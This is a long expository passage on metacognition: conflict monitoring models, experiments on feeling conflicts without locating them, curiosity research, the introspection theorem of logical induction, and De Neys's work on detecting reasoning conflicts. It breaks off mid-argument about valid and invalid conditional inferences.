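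The conflict formula misses this case because it only adds up conflicts between pairs of claims. A network with inhibitory links only between incompatible claims has none among "P", "if P then Q" and "not Q", so its conflict is zero. One remedy is to add a unit for "Q" that becomes active when "P" and "if P then Q" are both active. "Q" and "not Q" are incompatible, so if their activations are 0.6 and 0.4, the conflict is again 0.24. But this conflict is between "not Q", which the text states, and "Q", which the reader has inferred. If she doesn't realize she inferred "Q", she won't find both sides of the conflict by searching the text.

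### Feeling a conflict whose cause is invisible

This shows only that a mind *could* register a conflict without locating it. *The temporal dynamics of metacognition* (Desender, Van Opstal and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people feel conflicts they cannot trace, using arrows that nobody could see to create the conflicts.

Participants pressed one of two keys to show whether an arrow on a screen pointed left or right. A smaller arrow, the prime, appeared just before it for 34 milliseconds. The larger arrow fitted exactly around the prime's position, which prevents people from seeing the prime. On half of the trials, the prime pointed the opposite way and so prompted the wrong response. After each response, participants said whether they had experienced "rather more" or "rather less" difficulty. The researchers told them about the primes only after the main experiment.

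Responses took 486 milliseconds when the prime pointed the wrong way and 445 when it pointed the right way. On 59% of trials, participants correctly reported more difficulty when there was a conflict or less when there was none; guessing would give 50%. But in a separate test, when they knew about the primes and tried to say which way the primes pointed, participants did no better than chance.

The feeling does not seem to come only from participants noticing that they were responding slowly. When the researchers matched each trial without a conflict to a conflict trial whose response time was within 5 milliseconds, participants still classified 57% of these trials correctly.

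These figures come from only 15 of the 31 people tested, but the exclusions did not inflate them. Across all 31, accuracy was higher, at 64%, or 61% with response times matched. The researchers were also recording brain activity, and they lost seven people's recordings, mostly because of sweat in hot weather. They left out nine more who had too few trials of some type to analyze, seven of them because they rarely misclassified a trial.

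Desender, Teuchies and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive Awareness of Difficulty in Action Selection*, found a similar effect in 30 people who rated difficulty on a circular scale from 0 to 360 degrees. The average rating was 156.6 when the prime conflicted with the correct response, 146.3 when it agreed, and 145.8 when it pointed in neither direction. None of the participants had noticed the primes, although three reported seeing a flash. The effect is statistically reliable, but a difference of about ten degrees out of 360 suggests that the feeling was faint.

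The feeling is also ambiguous. In the 2016 experiment, about 38% of the trials that people called more difficult contained no conflict. People responded more slowly on these trials than on other conflict-free trials, and the researchers suggest that the participants were distracted. If so, a conflict and a lapse of attention can both lead people to answer "rather more difficulty", just as different pairs of activations can produce the same 0.24.

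The experiments are good evidence that people can feel a conflict without knowing its source. They are weaker evidence about why this happens, because the researchers had made the source invisible. The participants could not have traced the feeling to the prime, however detailed their internal signals were, but the manager has both claims in front of her. The participants were also judging how hard it was to press a key, and the researchers had told them to expect equal numbers of harder and easier trials, whereas nobody had told the manager to expect a problem.

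It is also unclear what people sense when they feel a conflict. The 2021 paper asks whether they have direct access to their own thinking or infer its state from its effects. The authors suggest that conflict raises bodily arousal and that people may notice signs of this, such as a faster heartbeat. They call the idea speculative and propose testing it by recording heart activity and skin conductance while people rate difficulty. They also mention a study in which people judging difficulty relied on activity in the thumbs they used to respond. If feelings of conflict do come from the body, people could lose even more information about the conflict, since a heart can beat faster for many reasons.

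Some evidence suggests that the feeling affects what people do next. People are usually less affected by a conflict if they have just dealt with another one. Desender, Van Opstal and Van den Bussche (2014), in *Feeling the Conflict*, found this adjustment only after trials on which people had felt a conflict. When the feeling and the actual conflict did not match, the adjustment in error rates followed the feeling. But van Gaal, Lamme and Ridderinkhof (2010), in *Unconsciously triggered conflict adaptation*, found adjustment after conflicts from both strongly hidden and more visible primes. The two results may be compatible, because van Gaal and his coauthors varied whether people could see the prime, and someone can feel a conflict without seeing what caused it.

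### Whether a feeling is more than one number

One objection to the argument from the conflict formula is that a feeling carries more information than a single number. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, metacognitive feelings have an intensity and a valence, which indicates likely success or failure. They also differ in kind, so if the manager has a feeling of incoherence, she already knows something about the problem. The feeling suggests that parts of the memo do not fit together, rather than that she has failed to understand a word or is getting bored.

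That is some progress toward identification, but it doesn't help her locate the problem unless the feeling varies with which claims clash. If she can have ten kinds of feeling, each at ten distinguishable intensities, these 100 feelings could divide the 4,950 pairs of claims into at most 100 sets, and even that would require each feeling to occur only with particular pairs. This seems unlikely because, according to the encyclopedia, such feelings depend on how the processing is going, not on the content being processed.

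The timing of a feeling is more informative. If the manager becomes uneasy as she reads claim 7, that claim is probably involved, and she has only the six earlier claims to compare it with. In a report of 100 claims, unease at claim 70 would reduce the candidates from 4,950 pairs to 69. This may be why Simon could trace his surprise about the Milwaukee budget.

But the unease may lag behind its cause. In Botvinick's model, the signal that adjusts control is a running average. In one simulation, three quarters of each new value came from the previous value and a quarter from conflict in the latest trial. If unease builds up in the same way, the manager may not notice it until she is several lines past the claim that set it off, or until she puts the memo down.

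Some evidence suggests that the mind tracks more than just the overall level of conflict. In certain versions of the Stroop task, some words usually appear in their own color while others usually appear in a different one. People learn to be less affected by the words that usually mismatch, even when all the words are mixed together. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, showed that the original model does not reproduce this effect, because it adjusts to the overall level of conflict, which is the same whichever word comes next. They built a version that can adjust control separately for individual items.

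So part of the mind may connect conflicts with the items that cause them. This weakens the claim that all such information is lost in a single total, and Botvinick and colleagues themselves listed the richness of the conflict signal as an open question. However, the effect is on performance, and it doesn't show that people can feel or report which word is causing the conflict.

### What a log would add

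A mind could also keep the details. Kammerer and Frankish point out that people cannot introspect when or in what circumstances they acquired a belief, but that we can imagine a system that easily could, much as a computer records when each of its files changed. A system with a good enough record could presumably look up which claims had contributed to an alarm.

A runnable version of Botvinick's model, Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, logs the activation of the response units during a trial. Anyone with the log can see whether a given conflict value came from activations of 0.6 and 0.4 or of 0.3 and 0.8.

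This objection refutes the claim that low-level access is impossible in principle. The conflict formula shows only that a system can't recover the parts once it has discarded them and kept only the total. Whether a particular mind keeps the parts depends on how it is built. Keeping them all would be wasteful, though, because a network that compared every pair among 100 claims would produce almost five million products in 1,000 time steps, and few would ever be useful.

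Even a complete log would not explain the conflict. In a tiny network with labeled units, it would show where the conflict is, because one could see that "red" and "green" were both active. But it would not show why those responses are incompatible or which of several causes made the difference. When the word "red" appears in green ink, the word and the ink both contribute to the conflict. So does a weak focus on the task, because in the model the conflict rises when the instruction unit is less active. A full log would include all three, but to find out how much each mattered, someone would have to change them one at a time, run the model again and compare the results.

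A complete record of the manager's brain activity also could not support the statement "Claim 3 made me uneasy" until someone had worked out which activity represented claim 3 and what she would have felt without it. If she studied the record herself, she would have to work this out much as a neuroscientist with excellent data would.

### A reasoner that knows its own probabilities

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) defines an idealized reasoner that provably comes to know its own current beliefs, which helps show what such knowledge includes. This reasoner, called a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them and revises these probabilities each day. The paper also constructs a program that meets the definition.

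The program works like a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the probability the program assigns to the statement. The program simulates traders, each of whom follows a strategy that a computer can calculate efficiently. Every day it sets prices at which the traders can gain almost nothing. As a result, no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

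Since the inductor is itself a program, some mathematical statements describe its own probabilities. Let Pₙ(φₙ) be the probability that it gives on day n to a statement φₙ, and let Sₙ be the statement "Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ and bₙ". The paper's introspection theorem applies whenever there is an efficient way to generate the statements φₙ, and it allows the bounds aₙ and bₙ to depend on the inductor's own prices. Choose any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink toward zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking toward zero, such that on every day n:

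- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the inductor gives Sₙ a probability above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, it gives Sₙ a probability below εₙ.

For example, suppose the bounds are 0.6 and 0.8, on a day when the margin is 0.01 and the error is already small. If the inductor's probability for φ is 0.7, it assigns a probability near 1 to the statement that its probability for φ is between 0.6 and 0.8. If its probability for φ is 0.85, it assigns that statement a probability near 0. If its probability for φ is 0.605, the theorem guarantees nothing, because 0.605 is within 0.01 of the lower bound.

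This works because traders can react to the current prices. Suppose shares in φ cost 70 cents, while shares in "the price of φ is between 60 and 80 cents" are cheap. A trader can buy the cheap shares and later collect a dollar for each. If the inductor kept making this kind of mistake, the trader's profits would grow without limit, which the construction rules out.

The margin matters when a statement refers to itself. For example, "The inductor's probability for this statement today is below 0.8" is true if the inductor gives it a probability below 0.8 and false otherwise. Over time the probabilities for such statements converge on 0.8, so closely that no trader can predict which side they will fall on. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper, calls the same result "self-knowledge" and compares the situation to that of a person trying to predict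 what a brain scanner will find about her belief in that very prediction.

The theorem only describes what happens in the long run over a whole sequence of statements, and it doesn't give a day by which the errors will be small. The authors say it is hard to know whether the inductor will be right about itself for a particular statement on a particular day, because it may not yet have learned how the statement relates to its own probabilities.

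The theorem also covers only the probabilities, not how they arose. An inductor can correctly estimate that its probability for φ is 0.7 without being able to identify which traders pushed the price up, what patterns they were responding to, or how the program found that day's prices. The price isn't enough to identify the traders, because many combinations of them could produce the same price. Statements about these steps are also mathematical statements, so the inductor might learn to predict some of them, as it learns to predict other long computations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

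In the same framework, a trader can profit from an error without locating it. Suppose that exactly three statements in every group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three. If the seven prices add up to $4, at least one must be too high. A trader can sell one share of each statement for a total of $4, pay out $3 once the three true statements are known, and keep $1. The inductor learns to prevent such profits by keeping the total close to $3, even while each statement remains uncertain.

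The paper's result about inconsistent theories comes even closer to the manager's situation. Suppose an efficient procedure generates a series of theories, each containing a contradiction. The inductor learns to be almost certain by day n that the nth theory is inconsistent, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is extremely long. It learns a pattern that holds across the series, so it can be right about a theory without having found the contradiction in it. The manager may have done something similar. If she has read many memos by this writer and they often contained mistakes, she might feel uneasy about this one before claims 3 and 7 affect her. Her unease would be justified and the memo would contain a real contradiction, but that contradiction would not have caused her unease.

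## Curiosity as a sign of missing or mistaken knowledge

After reading the memo, the manager may be curious as well as uneasy, because she wants to find out what is wrong with it. Most psychologists who study curiosity think it starts with a comparison, but they disagree about what the mind compares. The answer affects how well people can explain their own curiosity, since they have to guess what made them curious unless they are aware of both sides of the comparison and not just its result.

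### What the mind compares

Daniel Berlyne, whose three conditions the conflict formula meets, thought that conflict also causes curiosity. *Piquing Curiosity* (McNeely-White and Cleary, 2023) describes two of his experiments. In one, people looked longer at an animal with mismatched parts, such as a tiger with a camel's body, than at a normal animal shown next to it. In the other, people answered questions about invertebrates and marked the ones whose answers they most wanted to know. They were most curious about the questions that felt most familiar. Berlyne proposed that people are most curious about things that combine familiar and novel elements, because the combination shows them that their knowledge is incomplete.

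In 1994 the economist George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity comes from a gap between what a person knows and what she wants to know. She also has to notice the gap, and someone who knows very little about a subject may not. Psychologists disagree about what the theory implies when a person almost knows the answer. McNeely-White and Cleary take it to mean that curiosity is strongest when the gap is small. In *Epistemic curiosity and the region of proximal learning* (2020), Metcalfe, Schwartz and Eich take it to mean that curiosity peaks at a medium-sized gap and falls as the person gets close to the answer.

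Their own theory puts the peak at almost knowing, which they call the "region of proximal learning". It describes two decisions:

1. When a person meets a question, she gathers whatever relevant information she can and decides whether it is enough for an answer. If it is, she answers and does not become curious.
2. If it is not enough, or if she learns that her answer was wrong, she decides whether she has enough to make it worth continuing. If she has too little, she gives up or her mind wanders. If she seems to be close, she becomes more curious and looks for more information.

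The best evidence for this theory comes from words on the tip of the tongue. People in this state were about twice as likely to want to see the answer as people who were not, and they later recalled 75% of such answers, compared with 52% of the others. McNeely-White and Cleary found that people who failed to recall something but felt déjà vu were also more curious and spent more of a limited budget to find out the answer. They searched their memories for longer too and came up with more incorrect information, so people can feel close to an answer and still produce a wrong one.

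Other evidence comes from an experiment with 40 trivia questions, described in *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (Frede, Bardach and colleagues, 2026), in which people were most curious when they were moderately confident of knowing the answer. The paper also describes later work suggesting that where curiosity peaks depends on which information is likely to be useful. In that work, curiosity peaks at moderate confidence when people expect to encounter things they already know something about more often, but when they are equally likely to encounter anything, they are most curious about what they know least.

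A person could easily report Berlyne's comparison when both halves are in front of her, as with the tiger. She could report Loewenstein's if someone has asked her a question, because she then knows what she is missing. Metcalfe's is harder to report. A person with a word on the tip of her tongue can say that she feels close, and often knows its first letter or how many syllables it has. But she has no obvious way to observe how much information her mind has gathered, or how much it would need before she gave up. The manager's case is harder than any of these because nobody has asked her a question.

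### Gaps that arouse no curiosity

People are curious about only a small share of the gaps in their knowledge. Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025) argue in *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* that detecting a gap is therefore not enough to cause curiosity. They propose that the mind also automatically evaluates each gap, for example by how new and relevant the missing information is and whether the person could cope with it. A gap that seems relevant but hard to cope with produces anxiety rather than curiosity. Someone who suspects her husband of an affair may want to know the truth when she could leave him or repair the marriage, but may avoid finding out when she could do neither.

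If this is right, a person can know exactly what she is missing and still be wrong about why she cares. The manager might say she is curious because the memo is inconsistent, but the same inconsistency in a memo about someone else's team might not have interested her.

Frede and colleagues tested whether pointing out a gap in people's knowledge makes them more curious. In each of two experiments, about 500 people took a test on six topics in elephant conservation, then chose whether to read or skip a chapter on each. Before choosing, half of them saw their score on the topic, based on three test answers. People with moderate scores were more likely to read a chapter if they had seen their score. Both groups had gaps, so having a gap mattered less than being shown it. But the experiments measured reading, and people might read to improve a disappointing score without being more curious.

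### Curiosity about confident mistakes

In *Curiosity*, Metcalfe, Vuorre and colleagues (2023) were surprised to find that people were more curious about their confident mistakes than about right answers they were equally sure of. This would not be expected if people are curious only about gaps they notice, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer thinks there is no gap.

In their Experiment 2, 80 students answered 128 general-knowledge questions. After each answer, they rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. On a random half of the questions, the computer then told them whether they were right. Finally, they rated their curiosity about the correct answer on the same scale.

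Students' curiosity dropped almost to zero when they learned that they were right. Learning that they were wrong made no real difference if they had been guessing, but it raised their curiosity by about 17 points if their confidence had been 90.

The researchers had predicted that, on questions without feedback, students would be equally curious about right and wrong answers given with equal confidence. Students presumably could not tell these apart beyond what their confidence already reflected. Yet at a confidence of 90, they were 14.7 points more curious about the answers they had got wrong. The same pattern appeared in a pilot study and in two later experiments that measured curiosity without feedback.

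Any second question might have this effect by making people think again. To test this, the researchers asked people in Experiment 3 how surprised they would be if their answer was wrong. They subtracted the rating from 100 to measure how strongly people expected an error. In Experiment 4, they randomly assigned people to answer either this question or the one about curiosity.

| Experiment | People | Second rating | Wrong minus right, at confidence 90 | 95% interval |
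|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 72 | Curiosity | 23.4 | 12.4 to 34.9 |
| 2 | 80 | Curiosity | 14.7 | 9.9 to 19.9 |
| Control | 50 | Curiosity | 11.9 | 7.0 to 16.7 |
| 4 | 56 | Curiosity | 7.2 | 3.4 to 11.2 |
| 3 | 48 | Expected error | 8.0 | 4.5 to 11.7 |
| 4 | 42 | Expected error | 3.4 | −1.2 to 7.9 |

The effect on curiosity seems to be real. The researchers did not preregister the study, and they decided to compare answers at a confidence of 90 only after seeing the unexpected pattern, but chance is unlikely to produce the same result in four groups of people. The size of the effect is less certain, since it ranges from 7 to 23 points. These are average differences, so they do not show how well a person could identify her own mistakes by checking which answers she was curious about.

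### Whether curiosity adds anything to a second look

Metcalfe and colleagues conclude from Experiment 4 that curiosity draws on information that a direct question about error does not elicit as well. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Experiment 4 found a reliable difference for curiosity and none for expected error, but this doesn't establish that the two ratings differ from each other, and their intervals overlap a good deal. A broader test across the whole range of confidence did find that the two ratings behaved differently, but the result only just passed the researchers' threshold (97.7%, with 97.5% required).

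Experiment 3 also counts against their conclusion, because the direct question did separate right answers from wrong ones. Averaging its result with Experiment 4's, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a difference in expected error of about 6.2 points, close to the 7.2 for curiosity in Experiment 4. The larger differences for curiosity come from other experiments, two of which tested students in person instead of adults online. So people probably become slightly more doubtful of their confident mistakes when asked directly, and curiosity may or may not be more sensitive.

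The direct question might also have been a poor way to get people to think again. A person who has just rated her confidence at 90 will look inconsistent if she then says she would not be surprised to be wrong, but she can admit to being curious without contradicting herself. Curiosity could therefore look more sensitive even if both questions prompt the same second thoughts.

Another possibility is that people had no second thoughts and their first rating was just imprecise. Suppose someone feels 80% sure of one answer and 90% sure of another but sets the slider at 90 for both. The first answer is more likely to be wrong, and her next rating may reflect the doubt that her first one left out. Metcalfe and colleagues mention an explanation of this kind but think Experiment 4 counts against it, and the data from that experiment do give a reason to doubt that imprecision explains the whole effect.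 Expected error fell by about 0.77 points for each additional point of confidence, while curiosity fell by only about 0.14. If imprecise ratings were responsible, right and wrong answers should have differed more in expected error than in curiosity, but if anything they differed less.

The researchers explain this by proposing that people judging their confidence look mainly for evidence that they are right and neglect whatever conflicts with it, whereas curiosity may take the conflicting information into account. They compare it to a magic show in which the audience sees a magician saw a woman in half but knows that something else must be going on. They also note that nearly all brain-imaging studies of curiosity find activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with conflict.

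Their later experiments support a link between curiosity and conflict, but not specifically error. In Experiment 8, after people answered each question, the researchers showed them a false answer and said it came from another participant. When people had been right with a confidence of 90, seeing the false answer made them about 12.5 points more curious than people in the control experiment, who saw no other answer. In Experiment 5, the other participant's answer was always correct. At the same level of confidence, it raised people's curiosity about their mistakes by about 7.5 points, but the interval for that estimate included zero. People therefore became curious when something disagreed with them, whether or not they were wrong. The manager could become just as curious about a sound memo if a colleague had misinformed her about when the team started.

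In all these experiments, each rating was about one particular answer, so the researchers had already identified where the mistake might be. They also did not ask people why they were curious. Someone who rated her confidence at 90 might have been able to say that a second answer had crossed her mind. The results are evidence that people can register a possible mistake without lowering their stated confidence, but they do not show that people were unable to say what was bothering them.

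### Predicting one's own curiosity

People who understand what makes them curious should be able to predict when they will be curious. Kim, Sakaki and Murayama (2023), in *Metacognition of curiosity*, tested this with a card game. Participants saw a card face down and won points if it turned out to be a heart. The card turned over by itself after five seconds, but they could click a button to see it sooner, usually by giving up points. Looking early did not change the card or shorten the game, so they gained only the information. Before each block of eight cards, they predicted how often they would look.

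Across five versions of the game, the 243 participants looked early more often than they had predicted, by an average of 6.6 percentage points. They made this error even though most of them played 18 blocks and had many chances to learn. In one version, people predicted the behavior of someone similar to themselves, and the researchers found no sign that the size of the error differed between versions. This is consistent with people predicting their own curiosity from the same general beliefs they apply to others, which is how Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own judgments.

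Making the predictions may also have changed people's behavior. In a further experiment with 336 people, those who made no prediction looked early more often than those who did. Kim and colleagues infer that the real underestimate may be larger than the one they measured.

The researchers suggest that people underestimate the appeal of information because it is intangible and because they cannot track how it comes to feel rewarding. However, the game is an artificial test of this, because participants had five seconds with nothing to do except watch a card or click a button, and some may have clicked out of boredom. Someone can also be bad at predicting how curious she will be and still report accurately how curious she is now.

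People's general beliefs about curiosity are also wrong in other ways. Metcalfe and colleagues (2020) describe a survey that asked people whether having a word on the tip of their tongue would increase their urge to find the answer. Only 25% said it would, although experiments show that it does. More people, 39%, thought they would be most likely to look for an answer when they were sure they did not know it. Someone who used these beliefs to explain her own curiosity would often give the wrong cause.

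### A feeling about oneself or a question about the world

People usually describe curiosity as wanting to know something, and researchers often define it that way. Taken literally, this definition requires a curious creature to represent its own knowledge. The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects in *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024) that there is no evidence that cats or rats, let alone birds or bees, have such self-awareness, though they all seem curious.

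Carruthers has argued that curiosity is instead a basic attitude of questioning, which resembles a desire but has a question about the world as its content. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a more recent paper on his university website, illustrates this with a chimpanzee who hears the second-ranking male in her group threaten the top-ranking one. Her expectation that one will win and her expectation that the other will win inhibit each other, and neither becomes strong enough to settle the matter. She then has an attitude with the content "who will win", which makes her look up and watch without her needing to think about what she knows.

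Something in the chimpanzee's mind still has to respond to her ignorance. Carruthers first suggested that the failure of both expectations was enough. But then curiosity could begin only after the mind had waited for one of them to succeed, and it often begins almost at once. He later proposed a separate signal of ignorance that builds up alongside the possible answers and competes with them. A model with such a signal successfully describes how people decide whether a string of letters is a word. Carruthers accepts that the signal represents ignorance and so is metacognitive in a minimal sense. However, it has only one function, and the chimpanzee does not have to think of herself as ignorant. The signal might also explain why people are curious about their confident mistakes, if it can stay partly active after an answer has won.

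The psychologist Louise Goupil and the philosopher Joëlle Proust agree that young children and animals can be curious, but hold that curiosity is a metacognitive feeling. In *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling*, Goupil (2025) explains that two kinds of monitoring trigger this feeling. The mind evaluates what information it needs and predicts whether exploring the surroundings is likely to supply much of it. Goupil and Proust argue that a creature can do this without concepts of knowledge or ignorance. They also argue that existing experiments and computer models fit their account and are difficult to explain if curiosity is a basic attitude of questioning.

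*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* also gives up the questioning attitude, but for different reasons. One is that a simple question seems to be either answered or not, while a young rat's curiosity about a new maze fades gradually as it explores. Another is that people weigh curiosity against other motives, such as fear of a bear they would like to watch, and it is unclear how a question could have a positive or negative value to weigh. On the motoric theory, the signal of ignorance directly produces urges to look, approach or sniff, and makes these actions attractive. The paper agrees with Goupil and Proust that curiosity depends on nonconceptual signals. It also accepts that metacognitive feelings help explain how people report their curiosity, but denies that these feelings drive curiosity.

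Both sides therefore think that curiosity begins with a signal that does not require a creature to understand its own mind, and they disagree mainly about what the signal produces. If it produces a feeling, the manager should be able to report that she is curious and how strongly, but she could not tell from the feeling what caused it. According to *How does metacognition work?*, a post on a philosophy blog, the mind evaluates its own activity with feelings rather than statements because feelings vary in strength and so guide action better.

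If the signal produces an urge, she might start rereading before she has a question in mind, and put one into words only when her colleague asks what she is doing. If it produces a question, she should be able to report the question without introspecting, and it may contain a clue. Her colleague would learn almost nothing about where the problem is from "What is wrong with this memo?", but "When did those two people start?" would lead him to claim 7. So he might learn more by asking what she wants to find out than by asking what made her curious.

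## Detecting a conflict in one's reasoning without naming it

Unlike the people in the arrow experiments, the manager could see both sides of the conflict. She is more like the participants in another line of research, who read everything they need to solve a problem, give a tempting wrong answer, and don't mention the information that contradicts it. The psychologist Wim De Neys argues that such people usually sense that their answer is questionable. If he is right, people routinely detect a conflict in their reasoning without identifying it.

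### A problem and its twin

Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler give a typical problem in *What makes us think?* (2015). A study tested 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Paul, picked at random from the 1,000, is 34 and well spoken. He has a beautiful home in an expensive suburb, follows politics and puts a lot of time into his career. Is he more likely to be a nurse or a doctor?

Most people say "doctor", because the description fits their stereotype of one. But the sample has 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and these base rates favor "nurse" by 199 to 1. For "doctor" to be the better answer, the description would have to be more than 199 times as likely to fit a doctor as a nurse. Suppose it fits 60% of doctors and only 3% of nurses. It would then fit 3 doctors and about 30 nurses, so Paul would still be about ten times as likely to be a nurse.

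This is a conflict problem, a task built so that the tempting answer differs from the correct one. To make a no-conflict version, researchers swap the numbers, so that the sample contains 5 nurses and 995 doctors, and change nothing else. The description and the base rates now both point to "doctor". A person who ignores the base rates should answer both versions equally fast and with equal confidence. If she is slower or less sure on the conflict version, the numbers must have affected her, even if she answered "doctor" both times. For this reason, researchers usually compare wrong answers to conflict problems with right answers to no-conflict problems.

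"Nurse" is the correct answer only if the description is not too informative. A description that mentioned giving birth, for example, would identify the person as a woman however many men were in the sample. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (*Biased but in Doubt*, 2011) therefore ran a pilot study to find descriptions that only moderately suggested one group.

### What people say and what they do

In 2008, De Neys and Glumicic asked people to think aloud as they solved such problems. According to Franssens and De Neys, the participants almost never mentioned the base rates, except for the few who answered correctly. Anyone listening to the others would have concluded that they had overlooked the base rates.

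Other measures suggested that people had detected the conflict. They took longer over conflict problems than over no-conflict problems, even when they gave the stereotypical answer. *Explicitly Aware of Conflict* (Newman, 2017) describes two more measures. In a surprise memory test, people recalled the base rates of conflict problems better. When they had to hold down a button to see the base rates, they went back to them more often if the problem contained a conflict.

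In a 2008 brain-imaging study, also by De Neys, Vartanian and Goel, people solved almost 100 problems. The anterior cingulate cortex, the region that is active in most imaging studies of curiosity, was more active during conflict problems than during no-conflict ones. The increase was just as clear when people answered wrongly. A region in the right prefrontal cortex that researchers associate with suppressing a response was more active when people answered a conflict problem correctly. De Neys and his coauthors concluded that people who answered wrongly had registered the conflict but had not suppressed the stereotype. This is suggestive, but the anterior cingulate cortex responds to both curiosity and conflict, so its activity alone cannot show which of them a person is experiencing.

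In their 2011 paper, De Neys and colleagues raised another doubt about these results, that part of the brain might respond to the conflict without affecting the person's judgment. To test this, they asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They also used a second kind of problem, which describes Bill as intelligent but unimaginative and asks whether he is more likely to play in a rock band or to be an accountant who plays in a rock band. The second option cannot be more likely, because everyone who fits it also fits the first, but it sounds more like Bill. In the version without a conflict, the choice is between "accountant" and "accountant who plays in a rock band".

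| Participants | Problems | Right on conflict problems | Right on no-conflict problems | Drop in confidence on conflict problems | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 undergraduates | Base rates | 20% | 95% | About 10 points | 0.18 |
| 147 undergraduates | Bill or a similar character | 24% | 96% | About 10 points | 0.14 |
| 126 pupils, about 16 years old | Both | 16% and 18% | 95% and 96% | 10 points | 0.26 |
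| 109 pupils, about 13 years old | Both | 7% and 11% | 97% and 92% | 4 points | 0.05 |

The effect size is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings explained by the type of problem, leaving aside variation from other known sources. When the researchers counted only wrong answers to conflict problems, the effect sizes for the undergraduates were 0.21 and 0.12, so the drop was not due to the few people who answered correctly.

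Participants might have worked out what the experiment was about by comparing problems, so the researchers also analyzed each person's first problem separately. On base-rate problems, undergraduates who started with a conflict problem and got it wrong were still less confident than those who started with a no-conflict problem (0.09). On the problems about Bill, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance (0.02).

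On the first problem, the younger pupils were no less confident in the conflict version, which helps rule out the possibility that the wording of the conflict versions makes everyone less sure. De Neys and colleagues had predicted this result because the ability to monitor conflict is still developing at that age, but they acknowledge that 13-year-olds may instead know less about probability.

Later experiments generally found the same drop in confidence. In *Recognizing biased reasoning*, Janssen, Velinga and colleagues (2021) found it on new kinds of problem, both when people made decisions and when they evaluated them, although response times were a less reliable sign. In *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave 63 students problems with less lopsided numbers, such as 700 nurses and 300 writers. Students who went with the stereotype were less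 confident on conflict problems than on the others, and took longer to answer them (5.0 seconds compared with 3.6).

### From hesitation to an error one cannot state

The case for detection without identification can be summarized as follows:

Premise 1: People who give the tempting answer respond differently to conflict problems than to no-conflict problems.

Premise 2: They do so because they are sensitive to the principle of logic or probability that their answer violates.

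Premise 3: They cannot say what the principle is or how their answer violates it.

Conclusion: They detect an error that they cannot state.

The experiments support the first premise well, at least for the average participant. The third rests mainly on what people leave out when thinking aloud, and they may leave out things they could have said. Newman asked 120 people to rate how aware they had been of conflicts in base-rate problems after working on them, and the average rating was fairly high. But those who reported more awareness were not slower or less confident than the rest, so it is unclear how well their ratings describe what happened while they were reasoning.

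The second premise needs the most explanation, because it is puzzling how someone could be sensitive to a principle she is not using. Many psychologists divide thinking into two types, fast and automatic or slow and deliberate. On an older version of this view, intuition supplies the answer based on the stereotype, and only deliberate thinking can supply the answer based on probability. But then a person would have to deliberate to discover that the two answers disagree, and she would need some reason to start deliberating.

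De Neys proposes that some principles are so simple and familiar that people apply them automatically. He calls the results logical intuitions. When someone reads about Paul, the description makes her think "doctor" and the numbers make her think "nurse", both without effort. She feels the conflict, but the rule behind the second answer does not come to mind in words, so she can report only a gut feeling. De Neys thinks people have such intuitions only about principles they have met often enough.

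There is independent evidence that correct answers can come quickly. Some people give them even when a tight deadline or having to remember something else leaves little opportunity to deliberate. In other experiments, researchers asked people whether a conclusion was believable and told them to ignore whether it followed from the premises. People were slower and made more mistakes when believability and validity conflicted.

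Pennycook and colleagues built logical intuitions, along with other fast responses, into a model with three stages:

1. The problem triggers one or more intuitive answers, and some come to mind faster than others. For Paul, "doctor" comes first and "nurse" slightly later.
2. The mind checks whether these answers conflict. If they don't, or if it misses the conflict, the person gives the first answer after little or no further thought.
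3. If the mind detects a conflict, the person starts to think deliberately. She may suppress the first answer and switch to another, which Pennycook and colleagues call decoupling. Or she may look for reasons to keep the first answer, which they call rationalization.

The second stage could work like the conflict formula, which measures whether incompatible responses are active but doesn't identify them. The model also allows for two kinds of mistake, since a person can fail to notice the conflict or notice it and rationalize it away. Rationalization makes it harder to judge a reasoner by how well she defends her answer. If the manager responded to her unease by thinking of reasons to trust the memo, she would have a better argument for the wrong conclusion than a colleague who had felt no unease.

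To test the model, Pennycook and colleagues designed a faster version of the base-rate problem, in which a single word such as "kind" replaces the description and participants choose between two options, such as a nanny and a politician. Because there is less to read, differences in thinking time are clearer. From four experiments, they concluded that noticing a conflict and overriding the first answer each add thinking time, and that people sometimes fail to notice the conflict.

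### When logic and surface matching disagree

A person may be sensitive to something that usually accompanies a principle without being sensitive to the principle itself. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025) tested this in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, using arguments in which the two do not coincide.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, since the same reasoning would prove that humans, who also need water, are flowers. Yet people often accept it. One possible reason is that they judge arguments by whether the conclusion matches the premises. An argument looks right to them if its conclusion reuses the premises' terms and is positive when the premises are positive, or negative when they are negative.

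Kosourikhina and Handley used two valid forms of argument and two invalid ones. The valid forms are "If P then Q; P; therefore Q" and "If P then Q; not Q; therefore not P". The invalid forms swap the second premise and the conclusion, giving "If P then Q; Q; therefore P" and "If P then Q; not P; therefore not Q". All four have matching parts. So if people's fast sense of what follows comes from matching, all four should feel valid, and the invalid arguments should produce a conflict in exactly the opposite places from those that logic predicts:

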